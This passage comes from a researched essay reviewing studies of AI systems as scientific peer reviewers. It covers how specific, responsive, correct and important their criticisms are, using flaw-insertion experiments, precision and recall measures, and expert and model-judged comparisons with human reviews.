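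Another reviewer had complained that a paper on image classification ignored other visual tasks. The agent offered two sample questions: how might the authors adapt their method to such tasks, and what challenges would arise? The reviewer pasted both into the review. The review became longer and mentioned the method, but a reviewer could ask the same two questions about nearly any image classification method.

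The agent's own feedback was also repetitive. Thakkar and colleagues give an example of each of its five main types of suggestion, and all five examples are advice on making a comment "more actionable" or "more constructive".

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed people who had reviewed for ICLR 2025. The reviewers found the feedback relevant but questioned how much substance it added. They welcomed help with clarity and resisted suggestions that challenged their judgment of the paper.

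One participant's feedback suggests why. The reviewer complained that the paper ignored earlier work, and named three of the missing studies. The agent replied that it would help to specify which aspects of those studies were most relevant. The agent could have given this reply to almost any complaint about missing citations, including a good one.

### Training a model on authors' replies

The ICLR agent tried to improve comments after people had written them. Ma and colleagues instead trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to write specific criticisms from the start. They used *rebuttals*, authors' replies to their reviewers, which often contain detail that the criticisms lack. For example, a reviewer may write only that the experiments are weak, and the authors may reply with the exact experiment they will add.

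The training had four steps:

1. The researchers collected reviews and rebuttals for 15,819 papers from three conferences. Software split each review into single weaknesses and matched each one with the part of the rebuttal that answered it. This gave about 40,000 pairs.
2. GPT-5.4 rewrote each weakness as a precise criticism with suggested revisions, covering what to change, where, how, and what the change should achieve. It used the rebuttal as a hint but wrote as if the authors had not yet replied. People who checked 500 of the results found 84.8% acceptable.
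3. The small model learned to imitate these examples.
4. The model then practised by writing eight answers to each task. GPT-5.4 scored them against a rubric, a weighted checklist, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The rubric's wording strongly affects which criticisms a model learns to write. For a paper on three-dimensional point clouds, a general rubric would reward the template objection that more quantitative results would help, and the model would learn to produce it. Ma and colleagues instead showed GPT-5.4 several of the model's attempts and how they failed, then had it write a separate rubric for each paper and weakness. The rubric for the point-cloud paper rewards noticing that the authors judged a toy experiment only by eye, and penalises complaints that the paper doesn't support.

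They compared four versions of the training, with GPT-5.4 scoring the overall quality of the results:

| Training | Criticisms | Suggested revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Imitation, then one rubric for all papers | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Imitation, then general quality ratings | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Imitation, then a rubric for each paper and weakness | 69.3 | 73.4 |

Training with the shared rubric produced almost no improvement. Rubrics for individual papers worked best, but GPT-5.4 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could inflate their advantage.

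Human raters give a more trustworthy comparison. On 200 tasks, they compared the finished model with GPT-5.1, a far larger model that OpenAI has since replaced. Counting ties as half a win, the small model won about 56% of the comparisons on specificity and grounding in the paper, and 49.6% on technical accuracy. Training apparently made the small model somewhat more specific than GPT-5.1, but no more accurate.

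These tasks were easier than reviewing a whole paper, because each model was told what type of weakness to look for, such as missing baselines or unclear assumptions. The real reviewers had also raised a weakness of that type in every case.

By the formula that counts tables, capitals and numbers, the model's criticisms averaged 0.96 after imitation and 0.57 after the practice stage, although their rubric scores rose from 0.59 to 0.65. Specificity therefore fell in the practice stage by Ma and colleagues' own formula, though they write that it improved. Perhaps the model had been adding references and numbers that contributed nothing to its criticisms, and training with the rubrics taught it to leave them out.

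### Citing without checking

A model rewarded for the formula's score could raise it by adding "see Table 2" to every sentence. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that people can game any measure of this kind, including theirs. Ma and colleagues used the formula only for evaluation, but their rubrics have a related weakness. As they describe the scoring, the judge gets each requirement and the model's answer, but not the paper. If an answer cites a table wrongly and the rubric doesn't anticipate the mistake, the judge is unlikely to catch it.

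They tested whether the model invents weaknesses by asking for types of weakness that a paper did not appear to have. In all 360 pairs of paper and weakness, no reviewer had raised the weakness and GPT-5.4 had found no sign of it in the paper, so the correct answer was "None". GPT-5.1 produced a criticism in 68.6% of cases, and DeepReviewer, an older model trained to write reviews, did so in 87.8%. The new model did so in 28.6% of cases after imitation training and 21.7% after training with the rubrics.

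This is the best evidence that the training did more than teach a style. A model that had only learned to sound specific would not be expected to answer "None", especially since none of its training examples had that answer. Still, the trained model invented a weakness in more than a fifth of cases. In one, it inferred a nonexistent formatting problem from the paper's discussion of Table 7. Like objection D, that criticism was false but referred to something in the paper.

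On a separate set of 175 tasks from newer papers, human raters found that 7.4% of the new model's answers overlooked something the paper already contained, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.1. But the new model presented one possible revision as strictly necessary in 17.1% of its answers, three times as often as GPT-5.1. A likely cause is that Ma and colleagues selected rebuttals in which the authors had agreed to do something concrete.

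The ICLR agent had a stricter rule for telling reviewers that they had misread the paper. It had to be certain and quote the passage that proved it. Thakkar and colleagues report that it rarely made such comments as a result. Requiring a quotation makes false citations less likely, but the agent may also have failed to report misreadings it had correctly identified.

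## Whether the review changes when the paper is changed

A reviewer can cite Table 3 correctly and still be objecting out of habit. To check, a researcher can change the pneumonia paper so that no patient appears in both the training set and the test set, then see whether the reviewer still raises the objection.

Stock complaints can't pass this test the way they can pass the others. A stock complaint can pass the shuffle test by using the paper's nouns, look rare if its wording varies, and become anchored by naming a table. But here the two copies have the same nouns and tables, so only the flaw can account for a consistent difference between the reviews. This makes responsiveness the strictest of the properties, although it doesn't guarantee that a criticism matters, since a reviewer could respond reliably to flaws as minor as missing commas.

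### What an objection is worth as evidence

Suppose that one in five medical imaging papers has patients in both sets. Before reading any reviews, an editor should put the chance of this flaw at 20%. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a reviewer has objected:

P(flaw | objection) = P(objection | flaw) × P(flaw) / [P(objection | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(objection | no flaw) × P(no flaw)]

Take a reviewer who raises the objection about 90% of papers, whether or not they have the flaw. The result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72), which is still 20%, so the editor has learned nothing. A second reviewer raises it about 60% of the papers with the flaw and 10% of those without. The result is now 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. Here is what the two reviewers do with 100 papers:

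| | Raises it 90% of the time either way | Raises it 60% with the flaw, 10% without |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 20 papers with the flaw | 18 | 12 |
| Objections to the 80 papers without it | 72 | 8 |
| Chance of the flaw after an objection | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of the flaw if there is no objection | 20% | 10% |

An objection is evidence of a flaw only if the reviewer is more likely to raise it when the flaw is present. The first reviewer catches 18 of the flawed papers and the second catches 12, but an editor would learn nothing from the first reviewer's objections about shared patients, because it raises them just as often when the flaw is absent. We therefore need the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate to judge how much an objection is worth.

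### Breaking the logic of 133 papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They looked at whether a paper's claims follow from its results because they wanted flaws that a reviewer could find without outside knowledge.

They describe a paper's logic as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, which are the paper's claimed contributions. A finding is sound only if all the conclusions behind it are sound and together support it, and conclusions depend on results in the same way. In the pneumonia paper, the 94% in Table 3 is a result. A conclusion might be that the model classifies X-rays reliably, and a finding might be that hospitals could use it to detect pneumonia.

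They made the altered papers as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the hierarchy from the text. It listed the claimed contributions, kept the empirical ones, and ranked them by relevance to the paper's goal. It then found the conclusions behind each finding and the results behind each conclusion, and recorded where in the paper each one appears.
2. The model broke one link beneath the top-ranked finding.
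3. It edited the relevant passages to match and left the rest of the paper alone. A model then checked the edit, and if it failed, the process started again with the next finding.

Each paper could have up to three flawed copies, one for each kind of broken link:

| Part changed | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Overstated it, turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or dropped a condition | A system that beat certain rivals now beats "all existing models" |
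| Conclusion | Added a result that the experiments don't contain | A 5% gain in accuracy is now followed by an even greater one of 7% |
| Result | Weakened or reversed it, so that it no longer supports the conclusion | A consistency score of 0.907 in a table is now 0.807 |

Any edit might change a review, even one that doesn't affect the science. Dycke and Gurevych therefore had another model make four neutral copies of each paper. The model switched sentences between active and passive voice in one copy, switched between American and British spelling in another, added small language mistakes to the third, and changed the layout of the fourth. If a reviewer notices broken logic, its reviews should change more for the flawed copies than for the neutral ones.

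The final set had 391 flawed and 540 neutral copies of 133 papers, all accepted at AI or language-processing conferences. Three researchers checked 92 altered copies and judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.20. Some edits did little more than insert the word "significant", and it is debatable whether that makes a paper unsound.

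Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 AI reviewers. Nine were ordinary language models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and two DeepSeek models, given either a generic prompt or a conference's reviewing guidelines. One was a system of several cooperating agents, and two were models trained on peer reviews, REVIEWER2 and DeepReviewer. The researchers compared the review of each copy with the review of the original on three measures: the number of comments related to soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score.

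None of the 12 reviewers showed a significant difference between flawed and neutral copies on any of the three measures.

The reviews changed, but not because of the flaws. Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the originals with reviews of the neutral copies, which had identical science. Depending on the system, only 27% to 57% of all the distinct points appeared in both. At those rates, two reviews with ten points each would share about four to seven points.

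This instability makes a single pair of reviews hard to interpret. If the complaint that the same patients appear in the training and test sets disappears when the team splits the data properly, it might also have disappeared after a spelling change. A fair test needs reviews of many copies of the paper, with and without the flaw, to compare how often the objection appears in each case.

### Could the measures have missed a correct comment?

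Suppose a review contains 20 statements, eight of them positive, and the reviewer then notices a broken link and adds one correct criticism. That criticism may be the most useful sentence in the review for the authors, but it lowers the share of positive statements only from 40% to 38%.

Dycke and Gurevych used averages deliberately. They argue that a reviewer can't mention every problem, and may leave out others when there is a serious one, such as a lack of novelty. But this means their main test doesn't check whether the reviews mention the inserted flaw.

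To show that the measures work, they built an artificial reviewer that was certain to notice. It took GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper and reworded it for each copy. For the flawed copies, it also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. They then ranked all the reviewers by:

z = |average change for flawed copies − average change for neutral copies| / standard deviation of the changes for neutral copies

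Averaged over the three measures, z was 1.702 for the artificial reviewer and at most 0.126 for the real ones.

This comparison makes the measures look more sensitive than they are. The artificial reviewer only rewords the same points, so its reviews of neutral copies should barely differ, which makes the denominator of z small. The real reviewers added and dropped points when the spelling changed, so one added comment would produce a much smaller z in their reviews.

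The large number of copies partly makes up for this. By a rough calculation, an average shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation would probably have been statistically significant. If the number of soundness comments typically varies by two or three from copy to copy, that shift is about half a comment per review. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these systems didn't comment on the broken logic most of the time, but a system that did so for one paper in five could have gone unnoticed.

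The experiment also included no human reviewers, who might have missed many of the same flaws. And none of the models is current.

### Removing the methods, or most of the paper

*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) made cruder changes to 508 accepted ICLR 2024 papers. GPT-4o both altered and reviewed the papers. One alteration removed essential technical details, one exaggerated the contribution, and one added typos and disorganised text.

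Removing the technical details lowered the overall score by an average of 0.07 on a ten-point scale. The other two changes each lowered it by 0.04. Removing the technical details also significantly lowered the score for presentation, but not the score for soundness, and the researchers conclude that GPT-4o mistook a scientific problem for a writing problem. The presentation score fell by less than a hundredth of a point, which seems weak evidence for that conclusion.

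They also had GPT-4o act as an area chair, working from the altered paper and its original reviews. In this setup, removing the details raised the overall score by 0.09 to 0.48, depending on the prompt. The reviews still described the complete paper, which may explain why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose.

Scores are an even coarser measure than the averages in the previous experiment. GPT-4o could have pointed out the missing details in its written comments without changing the score.

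If an AI reviewer relied mainly on the abstract, changes to the rest of the paper would have little effect on its review. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o different amounts of one paper and asked whether the paper had a strong research background and addressed an important question. The answers were essentially the same whether GPT-4o had the abstract, the abstract and introduction, or the full text. When it had only the title, it described another paper from the same batch.

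This is weak evidence, because an abstract is enough to answer that question. A question about how the authors split their data would have been a better test. The same team also found that rewriting a paper without adding new science raised its score.

### Errors inserted into AAAI papers

Biswas and colleagues checked directly whether reviews mentioned an inserted error. They had GPT-5.4 edit the source files of 120 papers from the 2025 AAAI conference to make 783 altered copies, each with one error. There were five kinds of error, one for each stage of the AAAI review system. Both the full system and a language model with a single prompt reviewed every copy.

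Another model judged the reviews. It counted an error as detected only if the review explicitly identified that error and the judge could quote the passage that did so. The table gives the share of errors detected by the single prompt, by the stage designed for that kind of error, and by the system's final review:

| Kind of error | Number | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
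| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

Examining a paper in stages clearly helped, except that the final review mentioned fewer significance errors than the significance stage had found. The system left out at least 13 of them when it compiled its findings into one review.

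Some of the misses may reflect good judgment. Two people independently inspected 35 of the errors and agreed that 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to raise. The 22 included six of the seven correctness errors, but only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors. The judge model seems reliable, because people who checked 40 of its verdicts unanimously accepted 39.

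These results look very different from those of Dycke and Gurevych, but the studies differ in several ways. The AAAI system is newer and more elaborate than most of the systems they tested. The kinds of errors were also different, and the judge looked for each specific error. Even the single prompt detected 43% of the errors, so the measurement method may matter as much as the system.

Biswas and colleagues report only detection rates, which for some errors are enough to show that a review responded to the edit. If an edit makes a table contradict the text, an objection that quotes the two conflicting numbers can't apply to the original paper. But other edits remove a baseline, and AI reviewers complain about missing baselines so often that some would probably have done so without the edit. Naming the removed baseline is stronger evidence of a response to the edit, but a reviewer could guess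 an obvious one.

The missing half of the experiment would be to have the system review the 120 original papers and the judge look for the same 783 objections in those reviews. At the pilot's cost of under a dollar per paper, the additional reviews would cost less than $120.

### Errors inserted into clinical trials

The highest detection rates come from medicine. In October 2026, Brian and colleagues posted a preprint on medRxiv that extended a 2008 experiment. In that experiment, 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read reports of clinical trials without knowing that researchers had inserted errors.

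Each report had nine major and five minor errors. Those reviewers found an average of only 2.58 to 3.0 of the major ones, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none.

Brian and colleagues gave the task to 15 language models. Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (2026) reports that the weakest model found 53% of the errors, the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the human reviewers found about 27%.

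Models might have read about the old experiment during training. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Gomenyuk, 2026) reports that the researchers therefore added trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in these newer papers, so memory can't explain its result. Two other Claude models scored the reviews against a fixed answer key, without knowing which model wrote each review. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 86%, so high scores were not limited to Claude models.

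In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but argues that the set-up of such tests has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. The human figure also comes from ordinary reviewers in 2008, who may have noticed some errors and not thought them worth mentioning.

Neither news report gives a figure for false alarms, which is again the more important gap for judging responsiveness. The errors included faulty randomisation and problems with ethical approval, which are standard things to check in a trial. Medical journals have a checklist, CONSORT, for what a trial report should contain. A model that criticised every item on such a list, regardless of the paper's content, would match much of the answer key.

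### Why detection is only half of the test

Since the early days of AI reviewing, researchers have counted how many errors the models catch. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* cites a test by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 found 7 of 13 inserted errors, about as many as human reviewers. It also cites a less favourable test by Kadi and Aslaner, in which GPT-4 missed major problems in 15 short medical articles and focused on typos. Models have improved since then, but the value of a current model's objection still depends on how often the model makes the same objection to a sound paper.

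The next table uses the detection rates of Opus 5.5 and the human reviewers, again for a flaw that 20% of papers have. The false-alarm rates are invented:

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of the flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, few false alarms | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| Model, many false alarms | 96% | 50% | 32% |
| Human | 27% | 2% | 77% |

If the model raised the objection against half of all sound papers, an editor should take it less seriously than the same objection from a human, even though the human finds far fewer flaws. If the model rarely raised it against sound papers, the model would find more flaws than the human and its objection would also deserve more weight.

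When Ma and colleagues asked models for a weakness that the paper did not appear to have, GPT-5.1 made one up in more than two thirds of cases. This is the closest thing to a measured false-alarm rate, but the rate is probably lower in ordinary reviewing, where a model can choose other topics.

### PaperCritic and the share of criticisms that hold up

Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, took a different approach and measured how many of an AI reviewer's criticisms were any good. They count a criticism as *sound* if its premises are correct, and as *substantive* if it raises at least a moderate concern about one of the paper's main claims. They then calculate two figures for each review:

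precision = criticisms that are both sound and substantive / all criticisms in the review

recall = known good criticisms that the review also makes / all known good criticisms of the paper

The known good criticisms came from human and GPT-5.2 reviews of the same 989 ICLR papers. GPT-5.4 labelled more than 23,000 criticisms and rated only 27% as both sound and substantive, and 45% as unsound or uncertain. On a sample of 226, its labels correlated with human experts' labels about as well as the experts' labels did with each other (0.62 versus 0.60).

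The researchers used this data to train PaperCritic, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They first had it imitate good criticisms, then rewarded it for a combination of precision and recall. These are the results on 100 test papers, again with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% |
| PaperCritic before training | 11.3% | 29.6% |
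| PaperCritic | 47.4% | 51.4% |

Claude Opus 5 made nearly three quarters of the known good criticisms, but about seven in ten of its own criticisms were wrong, doubtful or minor. Its low precision is the more reliable result, because precision stayed similar, at 27.3%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, while recall was only 54.2%.

Ryu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the reward for soundness, PaperCritic's recall was 53.0%, slightly higher than with the full reward, but its precision fell to 13.1%. A benchmark that counted only detected problems would have rated this version slightly better. Without the reward for recall, precision was 65.0% but recall was only 10.3%.

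Precision is related to the chance that a paper has a flaw once a reviewer has objected, which was 20% for one reviewer and 60% for the other in the Bayes example. Unlike a false-alarm rate, it depends on how common the flaws are. A reviewer who makes the same complaint about every paper will have high precision if most papers have that flaw. Ryu and colleagues didn't alter any papers, so we can't tell from their figures whether PaperCritic would drop a criticism after a paper's authors fixed the problem.

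Training also made PaperCritic's wording more repetitive. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of its criticisms after the imitation stage and in 71.9% of them after the reward stage. "But it is unclear that" rose from 0.3% to 41.9%. Yet criticisms with these phrases were 15.5 and 10.8 percentage points more likely to be sound, respectively, than those without them, possibly because questions and expressions of doubt assert less that could be wrong.

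Complaints about inconsistent notation also rose from 0.3% to 9.5%, but these were 25.1 points less likely to be sound than the other criticisms. In one, PaperCritic quoted an equation from a paper on reinforcement learning and proposed a correction identical to the original.

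## Whether the criticisms are correct and important

A specific criticism can be wrong, as PaperCritic's complaint about notation was, or correct but hardly worth making, such as "the caption of Table 3 misspells 'accuracy'". "Evaluate on more datasets" is generic, but it is right about the pneumonia paper.

An author can't tell from a criticism's specificity whether to act on it. Someone who knows the subject has to read the paper and judge each criticism. That takes a lot of time, and many studies use an easier substitute, such as another language model or a person who hasn't read the paper.

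### Ratings by scientists in the same field

Kim, Yoon and colleagues paid the full price. Their 45 scientists rated the criticisms of papers in their own subfields by answering up to three questions about each one:

1. **Correctness.** Does the problem exist in the paper, and is the criticism clear?
2. **Significance.** If the criticism is correct, would dealing with it meaningfully improve the paper (2 points), is it a marginal matter such as a typo (1 point), or should the reviewer have left it out (0 points)?
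3. **Evidence.** If the criticism is correct and at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism counted as good on all three measures if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
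|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. GPT-5.2 leads the best human by about 12 points in the last column, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 20. The other two models' leads are small enough to be due to chance.

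Subtracting the last column from the first gives the share of criticisms that were correct but too minor or too poorly supported, which is about 44% for the top-rated human and 26% for GPT-5.2. The AI reviewers' limit of five items probably explains some of this difference, because it gives them a reason to leave out typos. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. It does restrict how much they can cover, but it may well raise the percentage of their criticisms that are good.

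The percentages also don't show how many good criticisms an author receives. Based on the study's totals, the top-rated human review contained about 5.0 criticisms that were good on all three questions, compared with about 2.4 in GPT-5.2's review. This may be why the scientists comparing whole reviews thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on only 48.6% of papers.

The scientists disagreed most about how significant the criticisms were. When two of them independently rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 59.9% of the time, compared with 88.0% for evidence and slightly less than that for correctness. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31 for significance and 0.12 for evidence. The researchers prefer a different correction, Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided answers. It was 0.44 for significance, 0.86 for evidence and 0.82 for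 correctness.

The AI reviewers' main advantage is therefore on the question that experts agree about least. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But a preference that the raters shared, such as for confident, well-organised writing, could create a false difference. The raters also probably knew which criticisms came from AI, because they had to compare the AI reviews with the human ones.

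The ratings also help assess the AI criticisms that no human made, which the shuffle test can't classify as stock complaints or specific ones. About 26% of the AI criticisms in this study matched nothing in the human reviews of the same paper. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI criticisms that a human had also made. Among the criticisms rated correct, 57.6% of those that no human made got the top score for significance, compared with 63.5% of those that a human had also made. So most of the criticisms that only the AI made were real problems that the human reviewers had missed or chosen not to mention, although a stock complaint can be a real problem too.

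### What the scientists complained about

The scientists could add comments in their own words, and 260 of these described a weakness of an AI reviewer. The five most common complaints made up nearly three quarters of them:

| Complaint about the AI review | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignores what the field considers normal | 54 |
| Too harsh, or asks for work outside the paper's scope | 46 |
| Says something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
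| Repeats what the other AI reviewers said | 28 |
| Vague or long-winded, with no clear recommendation | 24 |

Only 24 of the 260 comments were about vague or long-winded reviews, although authors usually mean "vague" when they call a review generic. The most common complaint was that the reviewer held a paper to a general standard of good science that its field doesn't follow, which is another way for a review to be generic.

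The researchers sorted only the comments about AI reviewers, so the counts don't show how often human reviewers had the same faults.

One comment in the top category concerns a paper from the LHCb experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. GPT-5.2 wrote that outsiders could not reproduce the analysis. It quoted a passage explaining that most parameters of the curve fitted to the data came from simulations, noted that the paper doesn't list their values, and recommended adding them along with a compact description of the statistical model. The scientist who rated the criticism agreed that the information was missing but called the comment irrelevant. CERN keeps such material internally, and physicists don't expect authors to publish it except in special cases.

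This criticism would score well on most measures of specificity because it quotes the text, uses the paper's technical terms and correctly identifies something absent. It would presumably also disappear if the authors added the values. But the demand behind it, that authors publish everything an outsider needs to repeat the analysis, could be made of any empirical paper. GPT-5.2 took the details of its criticism from a close reading of this paper but did not account for the field's different rule.

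Someone from another field might reply that physicists ought to publish these values, and outsiders are sometimes right to object to a field's customs. Experts tend to treat those customs as correct when they rate criticisms. If most medical imaging teams tested at one hospital, for example, an expert might dismiss objection B as ignorance of normal practice. Still, a single physics team can't change how CERN handles its data, so the criticism gave the team nothing useful to do.

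The other case comes from a paper that projects future air pollution in China using CMIP6, a collection of climate models from many research groups. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that these models are known to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions and that the paper did not correct for this. It quoted a sentence about how the paper calculated future concentrations. But the paper includes an equation, with several lines of explanation, that adjusts the models' output to match measurements from 2012 to 2017.

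Like objection D, this objection is anchored and false. The mistake is easy to believe because the models do have this bias. A reviewer could raise the same objection to every paper that uses CMIP6 for air pollution in China, and would be right whenever the paper had left out the correction.

The quotation doesn't support the objection either, because a sentence about where the data came from can't show that a correction is absent from the rest of the paper. To show that something is missing, a reviewer has to search the whole text, and no single quotation can prove that they did. A journal rule requiring a quotation for every criticism would therefore not have stopped this one.

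Kim, Yoon and colleagues blame the amount of material. An AI reviewer may have to read supplements and hundreds of code files as well as the manuscript, and when it runs out of room, it replaces what it has read with a summary that may leave out details. That is plausible, but the model may instead have recalled a familiar complaint without looking for the correction, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

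Another 132 comments praised the AI reviewers, most often for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the authors' code (28). In a paper on using neural networks to describe electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 found that the main equation did not match the printed algorithm, and used the code to show why the difference mattered. No other reviewer checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed, and admitted that they don't usually read the code because it takes too long.

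### A comparison with well-paid reviewers

King and Worthington tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and its reviews beat the human ones almost every time. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university staff feedback on their drafts before they submit them to a journal. Experts choose reviewers from other institutions, and the service pays these reviewers well to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages. The study used all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality high or very high.

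Claude reviewed every paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for reviewing and could search the web.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each tuned AI review with the human review of the same paper. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), which notes that a figure in the study appears to show 134 wins.

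Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing where the reviews came from, and chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments, or 87%. A judge that always chose the AI review without reading either one would therefore have agreed with the editors 87% of the time. GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, so its 87% agreement with the editors adds nothing to the first result, although Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) emphasizes that the editors agreed with each other only 80% of the time.

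King and Worthington checked several other explanations for the result. Sina gives these figures:

- **Length.** In the 44 pairs where the two reviews were about equally long, the AI review won every time.
- **Style.** Claude rewrote all 134 human reviews in the style of an AI review without changing their arguments. None of them won, and their average score went from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10.
- **Choice of judge.** Claude and GPT took turns as reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons, and the AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model judged.
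- **Memory.** Claude might have read the published versions of older papers during training. Without web access, it averaged 8.2 on papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on papers from 2025 and 2026.

GPT-5.5 first made its overall comparisons without the papers. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs when GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscripts.

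The style check is reassuring, since Amirshahi and colleagues found that rewording alone shifts most scores of this kind. But rewording a human review doesn't add comments that were missing from it. GPT-5.5 also rated the reviews in up to seven areas, and the human reviews averaged only 2.95 on figures and tables, which many of them didn't discuss. A model that comments on everything has an advantage in such a comparison, even if an author would rather have two serious criticisms than a remark about every figure.

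### Who made more false statements

King and Worthington note other researchers' warning that fluent AI reviews can get overall quality scores that are too high even when they are generic or poorly grounded in the paper. They therefore checked what the AI reviews from the matched, no-tools condition stated about the manuscripts. A model compared each statement with the manuscript and counted it as false only if the manuscript contained evidence against it.

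| | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Statements checked | 1,039 | 956 |
| False | 57 (5.5%) | 152 (15.9%) |
| Reviews with at least one false statement | 37.1% | 64.2% |

In one example, a reviewer complains that a paper has no robustness checks when they are in Section 5. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same kind of mistake about the air pollution paper. Well-paid human reviewers evidently also overlook things that are in the paper.

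The model's checking seems reliable. People reviewed 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted Claude. The researchers also planted 258 statements, each made false by changing a few words, and the model caught them all.

Claude's reviews were wrong about a third as often as the human ones, and this doesn't seem to be because they were generic. A generic review could score well on this test, because a comment like "evaluate on more datasets" contains no claim about the manuscript that could be false. But Claude's reviews contained about as many checkable statements as the human ones.

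However, the test can't show that a criticism matters. Everything GPT-5.2 wrote about the CERN paper's contents may have been true, but the scientist still had no use for its criticism. King and Worthington's check therefore addresses the worry about poor grounding but does little about generic advice.

### Objections to the Harvard study

In October 2026, Heng Li raised two objections to the study's judges. He argued that GPT-5.5 is itself an AI, and AI systems think alike. He also argued that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would, so they couldn't judge the scientific depth of the reviews.

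King and Worthington's paper, whose October version is dated three days before Li's post, contains a partial answer to the first objection. The editors, who are human, also preferred the AI reviews by a wide margin. Having Claude and GPT swap roles helps less, because both could prefer the same kind of criticism.

The second objection is stronger. GPT-5.5 was given the manuscripts in one of the checks, but the editors never saw them. An editor without the paper can't tell that a reviewer has overlooked Section 5, or that an impressive-sounding request makes no sense in that field. The study could have asked the authors, who had already rated their human reviews, to rate the AI reviews as well.

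Li complains more broadly that no study has tested AI reviews under ordinary journal conditions, where authors must answer every comment. Under those conditions, a list of 30 minor points creates a lot of work for an author who could otherwise ignore it. King and Worthington didn't measure that extra work or whether the reviews led to better papers.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays further criticisms that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model devised the areas on which it later judged the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Erz still thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on drafts.

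The study also covers only part of a reviewer's job, because RapidPeer asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft, not to decide whether a journal should publish it. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the result for improving drafts but argues that an accountable person should still decide which papers are important enough to publish. Scientists and conference participants have also found AI reviewers weakest at judging importance.

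### What authors think

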